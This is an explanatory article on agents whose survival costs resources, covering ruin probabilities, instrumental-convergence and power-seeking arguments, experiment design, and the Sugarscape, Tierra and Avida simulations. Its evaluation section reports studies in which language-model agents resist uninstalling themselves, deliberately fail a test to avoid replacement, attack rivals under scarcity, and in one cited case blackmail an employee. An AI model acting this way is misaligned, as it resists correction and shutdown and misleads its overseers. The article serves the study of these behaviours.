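# What agents learn to do when staying active costs resources

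## How an energy budget works and how behaviour can come from it

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Most agents run for as long as somebody else pays for the electricity, but some stop unless they keep obtaining a resource. Simulated foragers need food, self-copying programs need processor time, and robots need battery charge. Some recent agents that run on language models need money or tokens (the units of text that such models read and write). Researchers have built these systems for decades, often for unrelated reasons, but the work raises a common question about what agents come to do when staying active uses up a resource.

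### The accounting rule and the risk of ruin

An agent's energy budget is the stock of the resource that it holds and spends, whether or not that resource is literally energy. Upkeep is the amount it must pay per unit of time to stay active, even if it does nothing. Nearly all the systems follow one rule:

energy at the next step = energy now + intake − upkeep − cost of actions

An agent is deactivated when its energy reaches zero, which may mean that it is removed from a simulation or halted in a way that someone can reverse. Persistence means only that the agent or its copies continue to run, and does not imply anything about what the agent wants.

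Designers define the parts of an energy budget differently. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with six language-model agents, every call to the model reduces the budget, so deliberation itself uses energy. *The Energy Society* (2026) makes its agents' survival depend on the number of tokens they generate.

Mathematicians study a simplified version called the survival bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", without knowing how much reward each gives, and a bad run only lowers its score. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the agent must stop playing as soon as its budget reaches zero or below, so trying an unfamiliar arm could end its play for good.

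That risk can be large even when the agent's stock grows on average. Suppose upkeep uses one unit per step, and at each step the agent finds two units of food with probability 0.55 and nothing with probability 0.45. Its stock then rises or falls by one at each step, with an average gain of 0.1.

Let *x* be the chance that the stock ever falls one unit below its present level. Either the next step is a loss (probability 0.45), or it is a gain (0.55) and the stock must later fall two levels, which has probability *x*². So *x* = 0.45 + 0.55*x*². This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.45/0.55, and the smaller one applies when the average step is a gain. An agent that starts with *E* units must fall *E* levels to reach zero, so:

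chance of ever reaching zero = (0.45/0.55)^*E*

The chance of ruin is 82% from a reserve of 1 unit, about 13% from 10, about 2% from 20, and about 0.25% from 30. Sigman (2009) derives the general formula differently, starting with a gambler who stops on reaching a target and then letting the target grow without limit. If gains are no more likely than losses, ruin is certain from any starting reserve, and a larger reserve only delays it. *The Survival Bandit Problem* notes that if no single arm gives a positive chance of surviving forever, no policy does, including one that switches between arms.

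This agent might have a task that is rewarded only in the distant future. With 10 units it has an 87% chance of still running when the reward comes, and with 20 units a 98% chance. Trading a share of the reward for the extra ten units is therefore worthwhile if the share is below about 12%. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation, so an agent that builds a reserve may simply be doing its job well, and saving is weak evidence of a drive to survive. Very large reserves are harder to explain this way, since going from 20 units to 30 removes less than two percentage points of risk. They could be explained by uncertainty about the odds or by a reward for the stock itself.

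### Four sources of the same act

Suppose an agent with three units of energy left abandons its assigned job and heads for food. Its designer may have written a rule that makes it seek food whenever it has fewer than five units. The foragers in Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s, go after sugar because their designers programmed them to. We learn little about the agents by watching them do this, although the results can be surprising when hundreds of them follow the rule at once.

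Selection can produce the trip to the food without any such rule. Selection is change in a population because some variants leave more copies than others. If agents that feed early leave more copies, early feeders will come to dominate, even if no individual learns anything. The behaviour then reflects what past conditions favoured. It can persist even if the experimenter removes upkeep, because descendants inherit it.

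In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, its way of choosing among them, to collect more of a numerical reward. An agent trained this way may head for food because the designer rewards a high energy level, or because running out of energy would stop it from collecting reward for something else.

Language models can also get survival behaviour from human writing, a source that older systems lacked. Before anyone puts it in a simulation, a large language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, including a great deal about hunger, pleading and fighting for their lives. A prompt can draw out those patterns even if the model has never had to spend resources to stay active. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer, more elaborate prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while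 more restrictive prompts reduced it in most. It attributes this language to the statistical weight of human talk about survival. However, the experiment measured only wording, and a model that pleads in text may not act to preserve itself when it has tools.

The source of a behaviour matters most for predicting what happens next. Rewording a prompt may be enough to remove a prompted behaviour, but a careless sentence in a later prompt may bring it back. Removing a learned behaviour usually takes a different reward and more training. Many current systems mix these sources. A language-model agent, which is a large language model that runs in a loop of observing, acting and seeing the results, may combine pretraining on human text, later reinforcement learning and a few hard-coded rules about its balance.

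### The budget as a goal and the budget as a limit

An upkeep objective is a goal, given by reward or instruction, of keeping the agent's own resource level up. Many agents have no such goal, only a budget that limits how they can pursue some other one. For example, a delivery robot might recharge only so that it can finish its round. If its designers rewarded it for the charge in its battery, it would have an upkeep objective. Robots with and without this reward may behave identically until the parcels are delivered, but after that only the robot rewarded for its charge has a reason to recharge.

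Some systems are built with upkeep as an objective. *OpenLife* gave its agents no task and organised each one around its own persistence. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also builds in this objective, by rewarding an agent for moving closer to internal set points such as an energy level.

Survival bandits are harder to classify, because the reward also refills the budget. In *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023), each choice adds one unit to the budget or takes one away, and performance is measured by the size of the budget and the share of runs that avoid ruin. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) gives the agent an explicit aversion to ruin alongside its aim of maximising expected total reward. A separate parameter, λ, sets the strength of that aversion. An agent scored on its bank balance is hard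 to classify for the same reason. Earning money, doing the task and staying active all call for the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from that behaviour which of them the agent is pursuing.

### The argument that most goals favour staying on

The ruin example concerns one agent and one kind of payoff, but a broader argument holds that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), written for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, describes "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract them. Omohundro used the word to mean tendencies and made no claim about feelings.

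Omohundro's standard case is a chess robot that selects the actions it predicts will best serve its goal. Because the robot can't play chess when it is off, it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off. Similar reasoning applies to resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) listed space, time, matter and free energy as useful for almost all goals, and pointed out that such a system has no built-in concern for anyone hurt as it pursues its goal. He considered the logic elementary, writing in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

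The weak point in this argument is the assumption that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will therefore pursue them. He writes that money would help him with plenty of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals can leave a useful means unused. Thorstad mainly targets a much stronger thesis, that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His objection does little to weaken the modest prediction that an agent will recharge its battery, but it does bear on how far the agent will go to do so.

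Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

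power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, and *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, being permanently off has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

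The proof that "most" reward functions favour staying on starts with any reward function that makes the off state best. Swapping the off state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay indefinitely gives a reward function that favours staying on. The more such states there are, the larger the majority of reward functions that favour staying on. If there are ten states to settle in, including the off state, and ten different rewards are assigned to them in every possible order, the off state receives the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. Death leads to one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes, so most reward functions make it optimal, in terms of long-run average reward, not to die immediately.

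The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complex settings are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The action that leads to more power is also not always the one more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because seeking power requires a detour.

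Thorstad objects to the theorems because an agent has one reward function, and counting rearrangements of it reveals little about what the agent will do. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either building a Dreamland would easily fix the danger, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent will do. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers try to specify good rewards, so some rearrangements are likelier than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position in between. It finds a precise sense in which power is a convergent goal, but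 adds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that power is a convergent goal does not help to predict the agent's choice.

An energy budget makes much of this dispute easier to settle, because the experimenter usually knows the reward and what happens when the budget reaches zero. If an agent earns a point for every step of work and an empty budget ends the work, avoiding zero is optimal under that reward, and nobody needs to count alternatives to show it. If the agent earns a single reward for one delivery, it gains nothing by staying active afterwards. Experiments are still needed to find out whether training finds the optimal policy and what the agent will do to others along the way.

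### What a good test needs

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers on those projects collected striking anecdotes but did not ask how often impressive signs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim signed. He found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing Nim, and that much of the time Nim could have been repeating signs almost at random until he got a treat.

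For agents with energy budgets, the most informative control is the same agent in the same world with upkeep set to zero. If it hoards just as much, upkeep is not the cause. Few studies run this control, but some remove part of the energy charge. In *The Energy Society*, larger models generally used up their energy fastest. The rules deducted extra energy for their size, but a run without that penalty showed that it did not fully explain the result. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) compares an agent under normal conditions with one under survival pressure, which faces dismissal, and so the end of its operation, if its company keeps losing money. *OpenLife*, which presents itself as a proof of concept, had no control group, and its agents could find out about the experiment they were in.

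An agent that picks actions at random will sometimes eat, share or attack, and where food is plentiful it may live for a long time. An agent's learned behaviour therefore needs explaining only where it differs from this random baseline.

The number of runs also matters. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a world without enough food. Agents using GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Every attack and sharing rate for these trials is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials, with attacks in five under the default prompt and in one under the game prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the trial is worth running a hundred more times.

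The agent also needs other options. If attacking a neighbour is the only way to get energy, an attack shows little more than that the agent can find the one option that works. Summerfield and colleagues make this criticism of a well-known experiment in which a model blackmailed an employee, because the scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the model's goal.

Even when an agent has real alternatives, it may act to keep itself running for the sake of some other goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by giving a model the same performance figures twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, and counting how often its recommendation changes to favour the role it holds. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use matched pairs of scenarios that differ only in who loses out from a decision. They define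 self-preservation purely by behaviour, as preventing, delaying or reversing the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed such behaviour in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Another pair, by contrast, suggests that agents sometimes act to avoid their own replacement. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

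## Sugarscape: simple rules on a landscape of food

In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) used Sugarscape to find out which social patterns simple programmed rules can produce. They began with agents that only gather food, then added reproduction, combat, trade and other activities.

### The landscape and the movement rule

The landscape is a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each cell has a capacity of 0 to 4 units of sugar. Two peaks of capacity 4 are in opposite quarters of the grid, with a valley between them and desert around them. In most runs, each cell's sugar grows back by one unit per step until the cell is full.

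Each agent has a stock of sugar, a metabolism (the sugar it burns per step) and a vision (the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west). At every step it looks at its own cell and the unoccupied cells in view, and picks the one with the most sugar, or the nearest if several tie. It moves there, collects all the sugar and burns the amount set by its metabolism, which is the same whether or not it moves. If its stock is then zero or less, it dies.

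An agent might start with a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2 and a stock of 3. The fullest cell it can see is two cells east and holds 3 units, so it moves there and ends the step with 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. The fullest cell in view is now the next one east, which holds 2 units, so it moves there and ends with 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. From there it can see a cell on the peak, two cells north, that was not in its row or column before. It moves there, takes 4 units and ends with 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. An agent with a metabolism of 4 in the same starting position would have had 2 units after the first step and none after the second, and would have died one move short of the peak.

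Sugarscape's agents build large reserves, but not in response to scarcity, because the rule they follow does not depend on how much sugar they already have. An agent with 500 units heads for the fullest cell just as an agent with 2 units does, and would still do so if the experimenter set its metabolism to zero.

### How many agents the land supports

In the first run, which Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* replicates, 400 agents start at random places with 5 to 25 units of sugar each and metabolisms from 1 to 4. Many soon starve, and the population drops steeply before leveling off at the carrying capacity, the number of agents the land can support.

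In the version that comes with NetLogo, a programming environment for such models, average vision rises and average metabolism falls as the population settles. Individual agents don't change, but those with short sight or high metabolism die more often.

Kehoe (2017), in *Replication in Agent Based Models using Formal Methods and Multiple Updating Strategies*, gave every agent the same vision and metabolism and varied the two to measure their effects on carrying capacity. It rose with vision and fell with metabolism. The hardest case was a metabolism of 3 on land where no cell held more than 3 units. An agent there could at best break even, so it could never build a reserve, and each step on which it gathered less than 3 units brought it permanently closer to death. An emptied cell takes three steps to refill, so each survivor needed the equivalent of three of the best cells to itself.

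The carrying capacity depends on how far agents can see as well as on the food supply. In another of Kehoe's set-ups, the population of agents with metabolisms from 1 to 3 and a vision of one cell settled below 200. Together they could burn at most 600 units of sugar per step, on a grid of 2,500 cells that each regrow one unit per step unless they are barren or full. Much of the potential growth was probably lost in places that the short-sighted agents never reached. With the same updating method, about 210 agents survived with a vision of seven, compared with 137 with a vision of one.

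Agents gather on the two peaks, and how they get there depends on how fast the sugar regrows. In one setting of *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a version from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science in Leicester, every cell refills completely at each step. Agents then stop at the border of a richer zone that they cannot see into, and some starve there because they have no reason to move. Slower regrowth keeps them moving, and more of them find the peaks. When a dense crowd starts in one corner, with vision up to 10 and sugar that regrows only every second step, waves of agents cross the grid diagonally, even though no single agent can move diagonally. The waves disappear if the crowd is cut to about 100 agents.

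### Who ends up with the sugar

To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell used 250 agents with lifespans of 60 to 100 steps, and replaced each agent that died with a new one at a random place. Most agents end up with little sugar and a few with a great deal. If dead agents aren't replaced, the distribution of wealth never settles, because the survivors keep accumulating sugar.

*Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* proves that in this version the long-run distribution of wealth is the same whatever state the simulation begins in, so an unlucky start does not explain the skew. The proof relies on very unlikely events, such as all 250 agents sitting in the desert with a vision of 1 while the sugar grows back everywhere else. Any state can eventually lead to such a wipe-out, and the wipe-out can lead to any other state, so the starting state has no effect in the long run.

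Differences in ability explain some of the inequality, but wealth also becomes markedly unequal in simplified versions where all agents have the same vision and metabolism. Age and location also affect wealth. An agent that gains two units per step will have gathered about 200 by age 100, while a newborn has at most 25.

### Adding reproduction, combat, trade, credit and inheritance

When the model includes reproduction, neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are of fertile age, both hold at least as much sugar as they started with, and there is an empty cell beside them. Each parent gives the child half its own starting amount of sugar, and the child inherits each trait from one parent or the other. This allows selection across generations, and in Epstein and Axtell's runs average metabolism fell and average vision rose, while the population stayed fairly steady.

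The size of the endowment affects how much the population fluctuates. In the Leicester version, endowments of 40 to 80 units kept the population within about 10% of its average. With endowments of 10 to 40, having children took little sugar, the grid filled up, and the population rose and fell in cycles of about 120 steps, longer than any agent could live.

Combat requires two tribes. Each agent carries a string of ones and zeros, the majority digit decides its tribe, and neighbours gradually copy digits from one another. Under the combat rule, an agent choosing where to go also considers cells held by poorer members of the other tribe, if no enemy nearby would be rich enough to strike back. Moving into such a cell kills the occupant. The attacker takes the sugar in the cell and part of the victim's stock, up to a limit set by the experimenter (Kehoe, 2015, *The Specification of Sugarscape*).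 When Epstein and Axtell also switched on reproduction and digit copying, the model produced hostile tribes that held separate territories.

Trade requires a second good, spice, which has its own peaks and which agents burn at a separate rate. An agent dies if it runs out of either good. It values sugar in terms of spice by dividing the number of steps its spice would last by the number of steps its sugar would last. Suppose agent A has 20 sugar and 5 spice, agent B has 5 sugar and 20 spice, and both burn one of each per step. A values a unit of sugar at 5/20 = 0.25 spice, and B values it at 20/5 = 4. The price is the geometric mean of the two values, √(0.25 × 4) = 1, so A gives B one sugar for one spice. They repeat this as long as both gain, here seven times. Before trading, each would have run out of one good in 5 steps, and afterwards each can last 12.

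In the Leicester version, trade raised the average population from about 115 to 130. *Growing Artificial Societies* also reports that trade increases the carrying capacity and sometimes increases inequality. Prices vary widely at first, then gather around a common level that no agent knows. Prices stay more scattered when agents also reproduce and copy one another's culture. According to Tyson (1997), in *Artificial Societies*, Epstein found that markets whose traders can die never reach equilibrium.

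Under the credit rule, a fertile agent that has too little sugar to have a child can borrow the difference from a neighbour and return it with interest, after ten steps in the Leicester version. Agents too old to reproduce can lend up to half their wealth. Some agents only lend, some only borrow, and some do both. The proportions stay roughly the same even when sugar grows back more slowly.

Inheritance divides a dead agent's sugar among its children. It increases the number of rich agents and slows selection, since a child with poor eyesight can live on the sugar its parents left. Tyson reports that average vision is lower as a result.

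### What the authors wrote in

Agents forage and fight according to programmed rules. An agent attacks because its rule treats a weaker enemy as another source of sugar, so the amount of fighting is not evidence that scarcity makes agents violent. Much of the benefit of trade is also built in, because agents can trade only when the exchange leaves both better off.

The skewed wealth, the diagonal waves, the population cycles and the spread of prices all come from many agents interacting, and no agent's rule specifies them. Researchers in this field call such results emergent. The credit hierarchy is only partly emergent, because the rules specify who may lend and who may borrow, but how many agents do each depends on how the simulation unfolds.

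Selection in Sugarscape could change agents' vision and metabolism but not their movement rule, so it could not have produced an agent that stopped gathering once it had enough.

### Do the results depend on how the program runs?

A computer with one processor has to move the agents one at a time. Epstein and Axtell gave every agent one turn per step and shuffled the order each time. They acknowledged in a footnote that agents moving simultaneously would need an extra rule for two that choose the same cell. Kehoe (2017) wrote such a rule and compared four ways of ordering the moves, with everything else unchanged:

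| How agents move | Lowest population | Highest population | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 127 | 145 | 137 |
| One by one, row by row | 150 | 169 | 161 |
| One by one, new random order each step | 167 | 199 | 181 |
| One by one, same random order throughout | 172 | 198 | 190 |

The population fell and levelled off in every case, so the finding that a carrying capacity exists is solid. The size of that capacity is less certain, because altering only the order in which agents moved changed it by more than a third.

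Whether selection favors better vision in Sugarscape depends partly on how the program schedules agents' moves. Kehoe found that when agents reproduced, average metabolism fell to nearly 1 under every method, but average vision rose only if agents moved one by one. When they all chose at once, several often picked the same rich cell and the losers had to take what was left, so seeing farther helped little.

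The population cycles have been challenged the most. Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, tried and failed to reproduce one of the book's graphs of large swings. They compared agents that all act once per step with agents that act at random moments, once per unit of time on average. With fixed steps, large swings often continued for 25,000 steps. With random moments, the population nearly always became stable, and only about 4 of 100 random starts on the standard grid gave large swings. They concluded that the swings are mostly an artefact of making all agents act in step. However, their agents started with only 10 units each, so having children took few resources, as in the Leicester runs where the population swung. It seems likely that the cycles occur only when having children takes few resources and all agents act in step.

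Kehoe's runs had the opposite problem. The population collapsed before step 2,500 under every method, although the book's settings for reproduction should keep it steady. Females are fertile for fewer than forty steps and need slightly more than two children each on average to maintain the population. A typical child takes about 37 units from each parent. Even an agent that collected 4 units at every step and burned only 1 would need more than 12 steps to replace that, and most gain far less. A small difference in the terrain could determine whether the population survives, and the book does not give the terrain exactly. According to *Computer code for the models of Growing Artificial Societies*, the original code was also unavailable on the Brookings Institution's site for many years.

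Other replications have gone better. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, report that their open reimplementation validates all the book's results. This shows that the results can be reproduced, but not how wide a range of settings produces them. *Artificial Societies, Virtual Worlds and the Shared Problems and Possibilities of Emergence* makes the related criticism that researchers can search through starting conditions until they get the outcome they want. Starting conditions can also mislead by accident. In a Leicester scenario with both goods and reproduction, but without trade, the population crashes in about four runs out of five and usually dies out soon afterwards. The crash happens because every agent starts at age 0, so the whole first generation dies of old age between steps 60 and 100. Trade does not prevent the crash, but it lets the population recover about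 four times out of five.

Axtell later studied timing himself in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), which describes an attempt to match Sugarscape's culture rules to an independent model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The results looked alike but differed statistically until the team let Sugarscape's agents act at random times, some more often than others. The same change reversed a result in Axtell's own model of how firms form. Growth rates varied less among large firms than among small ones under random activation, but more when every agent acted once per period. He recommends varying such details systematically as a routine check.

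### Agents that learn how to feed

In most later versions, designers still write the agents' rules. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021), for example, programs agents to take only the sugar they need when inequality is high. *You Only Align Once* (2026) instead places 100 language-model agents, which can revise their own policies, in a world of sugar and spice.

*How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) comes closer to testing learned foraging, although it doesn't use Sugarscape. It compares agents whose evolved behaviour is fixed at birth with agents that also learn during their lives, receiving a reward each time they successfully gather food. The study mainly measures how far each population specialises in one kind of food, so it doesn't show whether Sugarscape's population patterns would reappear among agents that learn.

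Some of Sugarscape's results would probably also appear if agents learned how to forage. Regrowth and upkeep limit the population however agents come to forage, so reasonably competent learners should reach a carrying capacity. The skewed wealth is less certain, because it depends on agents continuing to gather long after they have enough. A learner rewarded for every meal might do that too, but one rewarded only for staying alive would have little reason to.

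## Tierra and Avida: programs that compete for processor time

Selection in Sugarscape could adjust only a few traits, such as vision and metabolism. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, selection could change everything an agent did, because each agent was a short computer program that copied itself with occasional errors. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) treated processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space.

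### How a program lives and dies in Tierra

Tierra is a virtual computer that runs inside a real one. Ray chose this design partly because self-copying programs that mutate on real machines might become viruses that are hard to eradicate. Its memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and each program occupies a block of it. A program can write only to its own block and to one it claims for its offspring, but it can read and run code in any block.

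Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions and only copies itself. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, allocates a block of memory of that length, copies its instructions into the block one at a time, and releases the copy as an independent program. The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time and each later one takes 813.

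Tierra gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. Programs can't save these slices, so they can't build reserves as Sugarscape's foragers do, or die by running out of them. They die when memory becomes crowded. Once it is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as the ones above them die. A program also moves up when it makes errors, such as searching for code that isn't there, and down when it completes certain difficult instructions. Old and faulty programs therefore tend to die first, and a lineage persists only if it makes copies as fast as the reaper removes them.

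Tierra creates variation by randomly flipping bits. It does this at a low rate throughout memory and more often during copying, when it flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The system doesn't score the programs or give them a task.

### Shorter programs and parasites

If every program gets the same amount of processor time regardless of length, shorter programs can copy themselves more often. In runs with this rule, programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The 22-instruction program made its first copy in 146 steps, so it could make more than five copies in the time the 80-instruction ancestor took to make one.

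Length explains only part of the gain. The ancestor used about 10.5 steps for each instruction it copied, and the 22-instruction program used about 6.6. Another program, from a run of 15 billion steps, copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, compared with the ancestor's one, so it spent less time jumping back to the start of the loop. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call loop unrolling.

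Other programs saved time by using their neighbours' code. Programs in Tierra locate code by searching for short patterns, and the ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. A single mutation can turn the first marker into the second. A program with that mutation finds an end marker in the middle of its genome, calculates its length as 45 instructions, and produces an offspring without the copying routine.

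This 45-instruction offspring can't reproduce alone. But it can search nearby memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find and run a copying routine in a neighbour's block. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run. The host loses no processor time, but it gains a competitor with about half as much code to copy. Parasites can't take over completely, because when hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copying routine. Their failed searches count as errors, and the reaper removes them. The hosts then recover and the cycle repeats.

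Hosts also evolved defences. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of a resistant 79-instruction type, the parasites soon died out, although the same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Later, a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live alongside the resistant type.

A stronger defence appeared in an 80-instruction program that Ray called a hyper-parasite. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine never returned control to it. The routine also replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite then spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. Parasites died out, leaving a population of close relatives. Then 61-instruction programs spread. They could copy themselves only next to a similar program, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Finally, 27-instruction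 cheats appeared between these cooperators and took control as it passed from one to another. The sequence took about a billion steps.

Ray programmed none of these strategies, but he did let programs run one another's code, and a single flipped bit could produce a parasite. Tierra is therefore good evidence that selection will exploit this kind of opportunity when a small mutation is enough to reach it. It is weaker evidence about how common such opportunities are in other systems.

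Parasites may also have helped keep the population diverse. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. This is a single comparison, but it fits the cycles described above, since a parasite does best when its hosts are common.

### Avida: earning processor time by computing

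Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a way for programs to get extra processor time by performing computations. Each Avida program has its own memory and virtual processor, so in the usual set-up it cannot use a neighbour's copying routine the way Tierra's parasites do.

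The computations are logic functions on pairs of 32-digit strings of ones and zeros. NAND, for example, gives 0 where both strings have a 1 and 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 produce 0111. EQU ("equals") gives 1 wherever the two strings match, so the same inputs produce 1001. NAND is the only one of these functions in Avida's instruction set. Programs have to build the others by combining NANDs with instructions that read, move and output data. Even AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order, according to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, a recent Avida study.

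Computing a function speeds up reproduction because copying a genome takes processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, gave each program processor time in proportion to this product:

genome length × reward for each function it performs

The rewards ranged from 2 for NAND to 32 for EQU. The ancestor program performed no functions and needed 189 steps to make a copy. A descendant that performs NAND gets two steps for every one that an otherwise identical program gets, so it finishes two copies while the other finishes one. If offspring could land anywhere, this variant could grow from a single program to half of a population of 3,600 within about a dozen of the ancestor's generations. In the experiment, offspring landed next to their parents, which slows the spread.

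The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine rewarded functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. But the programs share a common supply of processor time, so once they all perform a function, it gives none of them an advantage. A program that then loses the function soon falls behind.

As in Tierra, programs die from crowding. Each offspring replaces a program in one of the eight neighbouring cells, or its own parent.

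### The evolution of EQU

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know whether random mutation and selection could build a complex function step by step. They chose EQU because it requires at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Only 15 of its instructions were needed for copying, and the other 35 did nothing. Each population evolved for almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with different sets of rewards:

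| Functions that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved when the simpler functions earned no reward, even though performing it still multiplied a program's processor time by 32. These populations had more chances to find it because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. On average they tried about 21 million different genomes, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned rewards. But the reward for EQU could affect selection only after some program performed it, and none did.

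No particular simpler function was essential. The 360 populations covered every way of leaving out the rewards for one or two of them, and EQU evolved at least once with each combination. The fall from 46% to 34% could be chance, since a drop that large would occur about 8% of the time if leaving out rewards made no difference. However, the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line in full. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 improved the rate of reproduction, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU appeared disabled NAND and cut the rate by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Only two programs had carried the harmful mutation,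 so the line nearly failed to evolve EQU.

The new function mostly reused existing code. In that first program, removing any one of 35 instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of those 35 also supported simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it also eliminated at least one function the parent program could perform.

The researchers anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair answer for biology, but the experimenters' choice of rewards still largely determined which abilities evolved in Avida. Tierra's parasites, by contrast, evolved without any reward for parasitism.

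### Specialists, teams and self-sacrifice

In the EQU experiment, a reward never ran out, no matter how many programs earned it. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues tied each of nine functions to a separate resource that programs could deplete. All nine resources flowed in at the same rate, and the population stayed at 3,000. The researchers varied that shared rate over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate.

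Communities of specialists evolved at intermediate inflows, with up to six species living together. The researchers defined a species as a cluster of closely related programs, but the six in their main example also consumed different resources, with one using a single resource and another using five. They could coexist because each member of a species gets more resources when the species is rare, so a dwindling species tends to recover. For example, if 1,000 programs share one resource and ten share another with the same inflow, each of the ten gets a hundred times as much.

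At very low resource inflows, performing the functions used more processor time than it gained, and the successful programs relied on their basic allowance. At very high inflows, the simplest functions could support all the programs, and a single fast-copying species took over. Diversity therefore depended on resources being limited but still worth pursuing. The programs had no way to attack or exploit one another, so the result does not show that limited resources lead to peaceful specialisation where theft is possible.

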